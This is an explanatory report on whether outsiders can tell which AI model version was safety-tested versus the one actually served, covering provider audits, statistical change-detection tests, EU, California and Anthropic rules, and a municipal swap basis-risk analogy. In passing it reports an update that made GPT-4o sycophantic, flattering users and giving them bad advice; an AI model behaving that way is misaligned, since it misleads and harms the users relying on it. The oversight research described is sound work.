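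### What outsiders can trace

These documents are useful only if readers can connect them to the model that answers their requests. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection a *chain of custody*. To establish it, an outsider must be able to find out which snapshot the company tested, whether that snapshot is still available, and whether it is the one now answering requests.

One definition of a *silent update* is a change that materially affects the behaviour users see and is not publicly disclosed. The same source uses a stricter working definition, which counts a change as silent unless the company links it to a named version and a date. OpenAI announced the April 2025 update of GPT-4o with a date but no version name, so it would count as silent under the stricter definition.

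Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host other companies' models. Their scorecard for the first group has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement notices and safety tests. The average score was 16.4. Meta scored lowest, with 8, and OpenAI highest, with 23.

A high total doesn't mean that outsiders can trace a company's safety results, because only seven of the questions concern safety tests. The individual findings are more useful:

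| What outsiders can find or do | Companies |
|---|---|
| See dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Read numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Request a documented fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Look up which snapshot an alias currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| See which fixed snapshot the company tested | 1 of 9 |
| Link an answer from the model to the matching safety test | 0 of 9 |
| See which snapshot the chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

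Anthropic was the only company that named the snapshot it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit because some of its published scores came from other snapshots. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card shows the usual problem. It gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but customers can request gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI doesn't state in the card which dated snapshot it tested, so a customer can't match that name to the results.

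Even a matching name would not prove that the tested version is the one in use. The provider supplies the model name returned with each answer, and customers have no public way to check which weights, system prompt and filters produced that answer.

Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but these are of limited help to outsiders because they mostly cover new models and prices. Abraham and Bucknall are inconsistent about how many companies document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, giving "four of nine" in words and 3/9 in the accompanying score. Only two companies specifically point out changes relevant to safety.

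The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases that DeepSeek documented under that name in 19 months. But a safety result published for "deepseek-chat" without a date could refer to any of the ten.

The hosting company Replicate offers a stronger link by identifying each deployment with a *content hash*, a short code calculated from the deployed files. Changing the files changes the hash, so an evaluator who records it can later request exactly the same version. Abraham and Bucknall argue that this shows no fundamental technical limit prevents such links elsewhere. A company can provide a hash without revealing its weights, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse. Hashes would be harder to use for a product like ChatGPT, where a single answer can depend on a router, several models and separate safety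 classifiers. The company would need to record a hash for each component, and customers would still have to trust that it was running the files it had listed.

Hosts also retire the same model at different times. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku through its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. So if a developer withdraws a model's system card when it retires the model, customers still using that model through another company may lose access to its safety results.

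Independent testing of the models can breach the terms of service. Six of the nine companies either prohibit benchmarking or have broader restrictions on competing products that could discourage it. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and according to press reports, benchmarking was one of Anthropic's concerns.

One person scored all the companies in this study. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. The finding that no company provides a full chain of custody is more reliable than the totals, because the researchers searched for counterexamples.

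Their results also don't show how often companies make silent updates, because they measured what companies publish. A company that publishes little may also rarely change its model, but without better records, outsiders can't distinguish it from one that changes its model every week.

### Why a change in behaviour doesn't reveal its cause

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a similar audit of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). None met the paper's full standard, which required them to name the tested version, show customers which version they were getting, and explain which changes would lead to new tests or limit earlier safety claims. Both audits relied on public documentation, so a company with excellent internal records could still fail.

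The researchers also ran four small tests of deployed systems. The first examined answers that steer a user away from harm without refusing outright. The second compared DeepSeek V3 across services. The third compared one deployment's answers across languages, and the fourth repeated requests over 30 days with the usual randomness turned off. They found that behaviour can vary with the type of answer, the service and the language, and over time.

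None of these differences identifies a silent update. Suppose a system refuses a request on the first day and answers it on the twelfth. The provider may have replaced the weights, edited the system prompt, loosened a filter or sent the request to a different server. Or it may have changed nothing, because answers can vary slightly between runs even with the randomness turned off. A difference between languages is even weaker evidence of a change, since the same model may refuse less often in one language than in another. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to change one component at a time, and only the provider can do that.

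Asking the model doesn't help either. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes requests sent to the same named model by two routes. About a tenth of the refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the recorded system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and the person making the requests had no way to tell which.

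### How to detect a changed model

Statistical tests can show that a system has changed even when they can't explain why. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that needs only ordinary access to a model. It compares two sets of answers and estimates whether the same model, with the same settings, could have produced both.

The tester first chooses a set of prompts. In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. Because answers vary between attempts, the tester collects about ten for each prompt from a trusted reference model and another ten from the service in question, making 250 from each.

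The tester then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. Let *A* be the average number of matches between two reference answers, *B* the average between two answers from the service, and *C* the average between a reference answer and one from the service. The distance between the two models is *A* + *B* − 2*C*. If both sets of answers come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero.

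For example, suppose each answer is a single word. The reference model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the service answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. A reference answer and one from the service match with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.32.

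Chance alone will produce some distance between two small collections, so the tester repeats the calculation many times with both collections drawn from the reference model to see how large that distance gets. If the distance for the real service is larger than in 95% of these repetitions, the tester concludes that the models differ. When the models are the same, the test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

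Gao and colleagues first tried the method on changes they made themselves. With ten answers per prompt, it detected compression and watermarking (hidden patterns that identify text as AI-generated) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights, a mild form of compression. When they trained a model further on computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time after 42 training steps, even though the prompts were about Wikipedia articles. So further training for one purpose can measurably change a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

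In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Because Meta publishes the weights, they could run the original models and compare the services with them. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit versions as faithful. Eleven of the 31 services differed from Meta's models, including all four from Perplexity. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would have expected fewer than one by chance. Each test cost less than a dollar.

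One of Perplexity's versions differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model, did. Replicate's version of one Llama model also failed. A content hash can show that Replicate's version has stayed the same since an earlier test, but not that it matches Meta's weights. All of Together AI's services passed. Liang co-founded Together AI. The researchers disclosed this and said they had not shared the work with any of the providers before publication.

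A large distance doesn't mean that a model has become less safe. On a programming test, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in accuracy. A model can change its wording a great deal without refusing any less often. It can also start answering a few dangerous requests while its continuations of Wikipedia articles stay nearly the same. The tester could measure safety more directly by using harmful requests as prompts and counting two answers as matching if both refuse or both comply.

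Regular monitoring also needs a stricter threshold for flagging a change. Someone who tests an unchanged model every week with a 5% false-alarm rate should expect two or three false alarms a year. Lowering the rate to 1% reduces this to about one every two years, but makes small changes harder to detect.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that costs about a thousandth as much as earlier ones, but works only if the provider reveals token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every possible token before it writes one. The researchers request a single token many times and check whether the average logarithms of these probabilities have shifted. They could detect a single step of further training, though such a small change may not affect safety. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test for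 outsiders without special access, based on the first token of each answer. For AI systems that use tools, *AgentProv* (2026) adapts the distance measure from *Model Equality Testing* to compare which tools a model chooses.

All of these methods are harder to apply to a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude, because outsiders don't have the weights to use as a reference. They can collect answers on release day and compare later answers with them, which would reveal many updates. But this would not have revealed the mismatch in o1, because OpenAI never released the checkpoint it had used for the preparedness tests.

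A developer could fill this gap by publishing a few hundred sample answers from the version it tested, together with the prompts and settings. Outsiders could then compare the released model with the tested one at very little cost. They would still have to trust that the developer took the samples from the version it tested.

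## What laws and company policies require when a model changes

Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has changed, but usually only the developer knows what it changed and which version it tested. The European Union and California both require a new report after a large enough change, but they differ in how fully they define "large enough" and how much of the report the public can read.

### What goes into an EU Model Report

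The EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes a model is one of them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a copy of the Code's rules for these models.

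Under the Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model begins with its first large training run, and whatever the developer later builds on that run is part of the same model. The two checkpoints of o1 would therefore count as one model, and an update months after release would still be part of it. A developer doesn't have to start over with each checkpoint, but the Act requires it to keep assessing the risks after release, for as long as the model exists.

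Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the Code must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. The report has to include:

- the versions the company sells or is about to sell, and how their safeguards and risks differ
- all test results that matter for understanding the risks, with a description of how the company ran each test and how the scores compare across versions and settings
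- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do
- the system prompt
- the foreseeable conditions under which the company's argument for the model's safety would no longer hold

A report with all of this would have cleared up most of the confusion about o1, at least for the regulator. But nothing in the list plainly requires the company to name the checkpoint behind each result. Although a company that tested several versions has to identify them to compare their scores, one that tested only a near-final checkpoint could claim that it had nothing to compare. That would be a poor reading of the Code, which also calls for tests that other researchers can reproduce. The Code could have ruled out that reading with one sentence requiring companies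 to identify the version they tested.

The last item requires the company to write some of its own triggers in advance. For o1, OpenAI might have written that the model's low cybersecurity rating depended on its poor use of tools. OpenAI would then have found it hard to cite better instruction following as a reason to keep the old results.

The company should give the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on sale. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, provided it submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the safety argument but need not include the full test results. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees which versions the company tested.

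### When a change requires an update

The Code requires a company to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" its argument that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include material changes in what the model can do or tends to do, whether from further post-training, additional tools or more computing power per answer. These examples cover the kinds of change OpenAI made with o1 and its Pro models.

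If the company makes such a change on purpose, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model. For other developments, such as a serious incident or the discovery that an old test was misleading, it has a "reasonable amount of time". The company must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant about them has changed or a more capable model is due in less than a month. Each update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

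The new assessment doesn't have to repeat every test, because companies can keep the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". OpenAI reasoned similarly when it kept the near-final checkpoint's results because o1's base model was the same. Under the Code, it would have had to justify the risks of the released model to the AI Office at about the time of release, but it explained its reasoning on a web page two weeks later.

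The word "materially" is the weak point, because a company that considers a change minor owes no update, yet it can hardly know that a change is minor without measuring something. The Code therefore requires lighter, often automated tests at points the company sets, for example after a certain time, a stage of training or an increase in computing. If these tests show something unexpected, the company has to look more closely.

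METR's example framework commits an imaginary developer to running quick tests whenever effective training compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before it gives the model new tools. The developer would repeat the full assessment after any material change to the model's capabilities, tendencies or configuration. Under these commitments, the released o1 would have had at least a round of quick tests. METR doesn't present the draft as its ideal policy and doesn't think it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

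Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, including those by outside evaluators. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days, a few months before the Code came out. A company that updates its model every two weeks could not finish a 20-day test of one version before the next was due, so it has a strong incentive to decide that most of its updates are immaterial and don't need a full assessment.

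### Relying on a "similarly safe" model

The Code also lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model, called the *safe reference model*. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result that was reported to the AI Office. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, and the Code treats this requirement as met for the company's own models.

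The newer model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on short benchmarks of both general ability and the specific danger. The company may disregard a small increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
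3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could expect to raise the risk materially.

If these rules had applied in December 2024 and OpenAI had wanted to use o1-preview as the reference for cybersecurity, it would have needed scores from the version of o1 it was releasing, because each version counts separately in comparisons under the Code. The published scores would have helped OpenAI's case, since o1 solved fewer hacking exercises than o1-preview at all three levels, but they came from the near-final checkpoint. The comparison would probably also have failed on general ability, since an OpenAI employee called the release version better than the preview in every meaningful way.

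A company with this status must still write a Model Report and justify its use of the comparison there. But it no longer has to arrange independent tests before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, publish a summary of the report, or update the report every six months. These exemptions are sensible for a model that really is weaker than its predecessor, but the public may never see the comparison that justified them. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

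### Who gets to see the EU reports

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms. The AI Office could therefore know exactly which checkpoint produced a score when customers who rely on that score do not.

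Outside researchers benefit more from the Code's rule on access to models. Companies that sign the Code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. This would let researchers test the deployed version directly, even if the company had tested a different one before release. Companies still choose the evaluators, but must publish their selection criteria. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. METR was in a weaker position with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's staff had to approve its public report.

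A mismatch between the tested and released versions that is disclosed only in the appendix of a long report is also of little use if the regulator lacks the staff to notice it. The experts who led the drafting said in a statement, which the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, that the AI Office needed many more technical staff and that its AI safety unit should grow to 100 people.

### California's SB 53

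California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and the National Law Review lists its reporting duties among those already in effect. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Developers have additional duties if they and their affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

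A developer must publish a *transparency report* before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report.

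This information is public, unlike most of the EU's Model Report, but the law does not require the developer to name the tested version or say how it differs from the deployed one. A document like the o1 system card of 5 December 2024, which refers to an unnamed "near-final" model, could apparently have met every item on the list. Giving METR an early checkpoint to test would not require a report, because making a model available mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

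SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantial modifications, but they don't have to write a framework, so the phrase has no definition for them.

Letting developers define which model changes require a new report has an advantage. Legislators would struggle to write a definition that still made sense after two more years of AI development, and a company knows better than they do which changes affect its models. But it also gives large developers a legal reason to keep their definitions vague, because California's Attorney General can sue them for breaking their own frameworks. If a company promised a new report whenever an update raised a model's hacking score by five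 percentage points, the Attorney General could check that promise against the company's records. A promise to report "significant capability changes" would be much harder to enforce.

A company can also change its definition of "substantially modified," but it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders could therefore spend up to a month judging an update by a definition the company has already replaced. The state must review the law's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it does not have to review what "substantially modified" means.

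### The ban on misleading statements

A rule against false statements may do more than the reporting duty to address mismatches between the tested and released versions. Frontier developers must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

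SB 53 bans misleading statements. If a company knew that an early checkpoint had scored 20% on a weapons test and the released model 60%, publishing the 20% under the released model's name would be hard to defend. Publishing the 20% without saying which version was tested is a more difficult case, because SB 53 contains no general duty to volunteer information. The outcome would depend on whether readers would naturally take the figure to describe the released model.

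An honest mistake would probably not be a violation. For example, Anthropic's contradictory statements about which snapshots of Mythos 5.1 it had tested were probably not a material error. They were only two pages apart, and Anthropic would have classified the model's help with known weapons the same way whichever statement was true.

The ban is also narrow because it concerns catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A company could publish an outdated score for self-harm or political bias without violating the ban, though other laws might still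 apply.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under these provisions, and only from large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. Developers would probably worry more about bad publicity from a lawsuit than about the fine.

A future federal law could displace SB 53, which does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. Anthropic has proposed federal transparency rules that would require developers to update their system cards when they "substantially modify" a model. If Congress adopted that wording, it could define the phrase or again leave its meaning to the companies.

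### Anthropic's reports at fixed intervals

Company policies can be stricter than the law or use a different trigger. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, the company publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. The report covers all models publicly deployed at the time, along with internal models that pose significant additional risks. It describes the models' safety as of publication, so it should reflect updates that came too late for the original system card.

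With a fixed schedule, nobody has to decide whether a change was material, but an update released just after one report might not be covered for up to six months. Anthropic also makes updates between reports for individual models, and version 3.3 of the policy, from May 2026, "refines" its approach to these updates (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval for tests. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished the latest round three days late because its teams were improving the tests, and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as making several attempts and keeping the best. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A longer interval can leave results out of date, but they can still be more informative than current results from a hurried test if the testing was careful.

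The policy also promises that Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons will include safety classifiers at least as robust as its first *Constitutional Classifiers*, the filters it introduced for this purpose. Anthropic says it will report changes in its Risk Reports. It can still let more requests through, as it did with Fable 5.2, if the newly allowed requests are harmless. To show that, the Risk Report would need to include results from actual attacks on the new classifiers.

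Outside review of these reports is limited. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, an independent party must review a report if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can also request a review.

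### Three changes under each set of rules

The table applies these rules to three changes that a developer might make to a model already on sale.

| Change | EU Code | SB 53 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint with the same base model | Listed example. If material, new assessment and updated report before release | New public report if the developer's framework treats the change as substantial | Next Risk Report covers the new version |
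| Higher computing setting | Listed example, with the same consequences | Unclear whether the same weights with more computing are a "modified version" | Next Risk Report covers the model as deployed |
| Loosened safety classifier | Not a listed example. Update due if the safety argument depended on the classifier | Unclear whether this modifies the model, but the developer must keep to the safeguards in its framework | Weapons classifiers must stay at least as robust as the first ones, with changes reported |

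The EU Code addresses Pro models most clearly. More computing can trigger an update, and the Code separately requires companies to adapt the computing in their tests so that they don't underestimate a model. A company that had already tested the ordinary model with many parallel attempts could reasonably argue that Pro added nothing material. OpenAI's selective testing of GPT-5.5 Pro is close to what the Code requires. The main difference is that under the Code OpenAI would have to defend that judgment to a regulator.

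How much loosening a classifier changes the risk depends on how dangerous the model is without it. If a model knows too little to help anyone build a weapon, loosening the classifier hardly changes the risk. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and the model's classifiers are an important part of the case for releasing it at all. Loosening them could undermine that case even if the weights stayed the same. The Code lists weaker safeguards as a reason to review the company's general safety framework, so their absence from the examples for Model Reports looks more like an oversight than a deliberate exemption.

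Abraham and Bucknall criticize current governance frameworks for relying on words like "material" and "substantial" without clearly stating when a company must disclose a change or test again, and they propose more specific triggers. This criticism fits SB 53 well. They also argue that the frameworks focus on the model and neglect the system around it. This second criticism is less fair to the EU Code, which formally regulates models rather than whole systems but names tools and computing as possible triggers and requires companies to consider the software around the model.

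All three sets of rules focus on very large harms, so they could easily fail to cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025. SB 53 might have required OpenAI to publish a new report if it considered the update a substantial modification, but the section on catastrophic risk would not have covered flattery and bad advice to individual users. The EU Code requires companies to consider risks to public mental health when they decide which systemic risks a model poses, but whether they then have to test for sycophancy depends on what they conclude.

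## Mismatched reference rates in hedging, and what financial rules make organisations disclose

Legislators have only begun to decide when an AI developer must report a change, but accounting bodies have dealt with a similar problem in public finance for more than twenty years. A city can protect itself against rising interest rates with a contract tied to a different rate from the one it pays on its debt. The contract protects the city only while the two rates move together. Similarly, a safety result for one version of a model applies to another only if both versions behave alike. US accounting rules require the city to disclose which rates it relies on, and often to measure how well they match.

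### How an interest-rate swap works

A *hedge* is a contract or investment that someone takes on to offset a possible loss elsewhere. For example, an airline might buy a contract that pays out when fuel prices rise.

Many US cities, states and public authorities borrow at floating rates, which follow the market and can change every week. A city that wants a predictable cost can sign an *interest-rate swap* with a bank. The city pays the bank a fixed rate, and the bank pays the city a floating one. They calculate both payments on the same sum, called the notional amount, which neither side hands over. The city still owes its bondholders interest. If the bank's payments match that interest, the city's net cost is the fixed rate.

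The two sides calculate the floating payment from a *reference rate*, an interest rate published regularly. LIBOR (the London Interbank Offered Rate), an estimate of what large banks charged each other for short-term loans, was a very common choice until 2023. Municipal borrowers could also use an index of the weekly resetting rates on highly rated municipal bonds, sponsored by SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms.

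Investors accept lower interest on most municipal bonds because they pay no federal income tax on it. Banks and cities therefore often set the floating payment in a swap at a fraction of LIBOR. The New Jersey Turnpike Authority used 67% of LIBOR in some of its swaps, according to Bond Case Briefs' *New Jersey Turnpikes Swaps Mean a Windfall Sort Of* (2022). The Authority told investors that the floating payment was "meant to closely approximate" the floating interest on its bonds.

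The Georgia State Accounting Office's *Derivative Instruments* (2009) defines *basis risk* as the risk that arises when a hedge and the item it protects depend on different reference rates. CDFA, an association of development finance agencies, pointed out that borrowers who chose a percentage of LIBOR for their swaps took on this risk, because the rates on their bonds could end up above the swap rate.

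### A worked example

Suppose a city owes $100 million at a floating municipal rate *m*, and has a swap under which it pays 3.5% and receives 67% of LIBOR (*L*). Its net cost is *m* + 3.5% − 0.67*L*, or 3.5% + (*m* − 0.67*L*). The 3.5% is the rate the city planned to pay, and the part in brackets is the gap between the rate it pays on its debt and the rate it receives from the swap.

| | Municipal rate | LIBOR | City receives | Net cost | Cost per year |
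|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates in their usual relation | 3% | 4.5% | 3.015% | 3.485% | $3.485 million |
| Rates diverge | 5% | 3% | 2.01% | 6.49% | $6.49 million |

When the rates diverge, the city pays about $3 million more a year. It would have paid less without the swap, since its bonds alone would have cost $5 million. With a swap based on the SIFMA index, its cost would have stayed near 3.5% in both cases, apart from any difference between its own bonds and the index.

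The gap can also save the city money. If the municipal rate fell to 2% while LIBOR stayed at 4.5%, the city would pay 2.485%, about $1 million a year less than planned.

### What happened in September 2008

The SIFMA index rose from 1.63% on 3 September 2008 to 7.96% on 24 September, according to SIFMA's *Municipal Bond Credit Report* (2008). SIFMA explained that municipal bonds had become harder to sell, largely because several major dealers had consolidated. For 67% of LIBOR to match 7.96%, LIBOR would have had to reach about 11.9%. LIBOR also rose during the crisis, but it stayed far below that level.

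The cost of a mismatch depends on how large it is and how long it lasts. For the city in the example, a rise of 6.33 percentage points would have added about $122,000 a week to the interest on its bonds, not counting any increase in what the bank paid. Over a full year that would have been $6.3 million, but the index had fallen to 0.90% by the end of December, according to SIFMA's *US Municipal Bond Credit Report, 2008 Q4*.

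The risk was already known. In a presentation that April, the swap adviser Swap Financial Group (2008) explained that basis risk comes from the difference between the floating rate on a borrower's bonds and the floating index in its swap. Five months later, the SIFMA index rose by more than 6 percentage points in three weeks.

The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported in November that the Los Angeles transport authority was paying up to $1.2 million a month in extra interest and thought it might have to pay $50 million to end its swaps. The price of ending a swap depends mainly on how fixed rates have changed since the contract began, so the $50 million is not a measure of basis risk.

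### Why borrowers accepted the mismatch

Borrowers and investors often knew that LIBOR was the worse match. In The Bond Buyer's *Libor Hedges Prove Risky*, Phil Condon, a municipal bond manager, explained that people were wary of swaps based on the municipal SIFMA index because they were harder to trade. In GlobalCapital's *GASB To Cut Special Treatment List*, Peter Shapiro of Swap Financial Group thought LIBOR's popularity had made this worse, because so many municipal borrowers had chosen it that trading in the municipal index had declined.

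Condon described investors who owned municipal bonds and used swaps to protect their value. They expected to gain on the swaps when rising interest rates made their bonds less valuable. But over two and a half weeks in August, municipal yields rose while LIBOR-based swap rates fell by 0.14 percentage points, so these investors lost money on both the bonds and the swaps. The SIFMA-based rate, which was a closer match for the bonds, fell by only 0.03 points, so investors using it still lost money on their swaps, but less.

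A mismatched swap could still be worth having. In slides published by the California State Treasurer (2009), the Bay Area Toll Authority calculated that its swaps had given it an effective rate of 3.77% since 2001, compared with 4.97% on an index of ordinary revenue bonds. On $100 million of debt, that difference saves $1.2 million a year. In the worked example, one full year at 6.49% would cost about $3 million more than planned and cancel two and a half years of such savings. The toll authority had an interest in defending its decisions, but its figures show why a ban on mismatched hedges would have been expensive.

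### What state and local governments must disclose

The Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB) writes the accounting rules for US state and local governments. In 2003 it told them to describe the terms and risks of their swaps and other *derivatives* (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) in the notes to their financial statements. Its project manager, Randal Finden, said in The Bond Buyer's *GASB Issues Derivatives Guidance* that the aim was to "remove the mystery" around these deals, so that readers could find out what a government had done, why, and what risks it had taken on.

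The rule seems to have improved governments' disclosures. *Debt-related derivative usage by U.S. state and municipal governments* (Stewart and Cox, 2008) identified 23 state and 23 municipal governments with contracts covering almost $32 billion, and found that their disclosures had improved. This does not show that investors used the information or that governments took fewer risks, and the rule had been in force for years when the municipal market seized up in 2008.

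GASB issued a fuller standard, Statement 53, in June 2008. A government must explain why it entered into each hedge and list the notional amount, the reference rate, the start and end dates, any built-in limits such as a cap, and any cash paid or received at the start. It must also describe any exposure to basis risk. The Washington State Auditor's *Note X* tells local governments to describe this exposure by giving the payment terms of both the derivative and the debt. In one of its examples, a government pays 3.9% and receives 67% of SOFR, the rate that replaced LIBOR in the United States. If the debt's terms refer to a municipal rate, a reader can see the mismatch without calculating anything.

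The Connecticut State Comptroller's *Notes to the Financial Statements* for the year to June 2009 contain a disclosure of this type. Connecticut had eight swaps, two from 1990, one from 2001 and five from the spring of 2005. The notes explain that the state wanted to borrow for less than fixed-rate bonds would have cost. They also give the credit ratings, the swaps' terms and their fair values, show which swap protects which bonds, and confirm that each notional amount matched the principal of the debt.

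### How accountants test a hedge

Under Statement 53, a government also has to show every year that its hedge works. If the terms of the swap and the debt match closely enough, no further calculation is necessary. The North Carolina State Treasurer's *GASB 53 Accounting and Financial Reporting for Derivative Instruments* gives the example of a $100 million swap and $100 million of bonds that both follow the SIFMA index. The swap's rate resets on Wednesdays and the bonds' rate on Thursdays, and the payment dates are 9 days apart. This hedge passes because GASB allows up to 6 days between resets and 15 days between payments.

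A swap based on a percentage of LIBOR can't pass this way, however reasonable the percentage seems, so the government has to measure how well the swap fits the debt. One method combines the payments on the debt and the swap, then compares the resulting interest rate with the fixed rate the government meant to pay. According to the Georgia State Accounting Office, the hedge passes if the resulting rate is between 90% and 111% of the intended one.

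The city in the example intended to pay 3.5%, so it could pay at most about 3.89% and still pass. At 3.485%, its cost is 99.6% of the target. At 6.49%, it is 185%, and the hedge fails. A government can instead compare changes in the value of the swap and the debt, which must offset each other to within 80% to 125%. It can also use a regression, a statistical estimate of how closely the two move together. This requires an R² of at least 0.80, with limits on the slope. (R² is the share of the variation in one that the other can account for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.)

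If the swap fails the test, the city can keep it, but GASB's rules no longer let the city use *hedge accounting*, under which it sets changes in the swap's value aside on its balance sheet. The city must instead count those changes as investment income or losses for the year, which can make its reported results swing sharply, and disclose that the hedge has become ineffective.

A government can run the test on the current year alone or on the whole life of the hedge. If the example city paid 3.485% for nine years and 6.49% in the tenth, its average would be about 3.79%, or 108% of the target. The hedge would pass on that average but fail on the tenth year alone. North Carolina's guidance also allows a government whose hedge fails under one method to try another, so a failing hedge can pass without being changed.

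GASB limits this freedom in two ways. If a government uses its own method, other evaluators must be able to apply it and reach substantially similar results. Calculations based on past data may also be unsuitable after market conditions change. For example, a cut in income tax makes the tax exemption on municipal bonds less valuable, so municipal rates may move closer to taxable rates than they were in the past data. North Carolina warns in its guidance that auditors could reject historical data after a serious market disruption.

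The choice of limits was controversial. GlobalCapital reported that a GASB working group had considered a maximum gap of half a percentage point, or a correlation of about 0.8. Brian Mayhew, the toll authority's finance chief, complained in The Bond Buyer's *GASB Issues Derivative Reporting Standards* that the first draft had been too broad. He preferred the final version and said all of his authority's hedges, worth about $3 billion, would pass. That may mean the rule was workable or too easy to satisfy. Tests based on data from before September 2008 could not have shown how the hedges would perform that month.

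### What companies must disclose

Companies in many countries follow IFRS 7, a disclosure standard published by the IFRS Foundation. Its hedging rules apply only if a company chooses to use hedge accounting. The company must explain how it decided that the hedge and the hedged item were related. It must also describe the sources of *ineffectiveness* it expects during the hedge's life, meaning the reasons why the two might not offset each other. If another source emerges later, the company must disclose it and explain its effect.

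The company must also report, in a table, the amount of ineffectiveness it has recognized. Readers therefore learn both the expected cause of the mismatch and its measured size, neither of which a warning that results "may vary slightly" would provide.

IFRS 7 exempts companies from disclosing the detailed terms of their hedges if they replace them so often that a list of contracts would soon be out of date. They must still describe their overall strategy and the expected sources of ineffectiveness, and indicate how often they stop and restart hedges. If the number of such hedges at the end of the year is unrepresentative of the rest of the year, they must say so.

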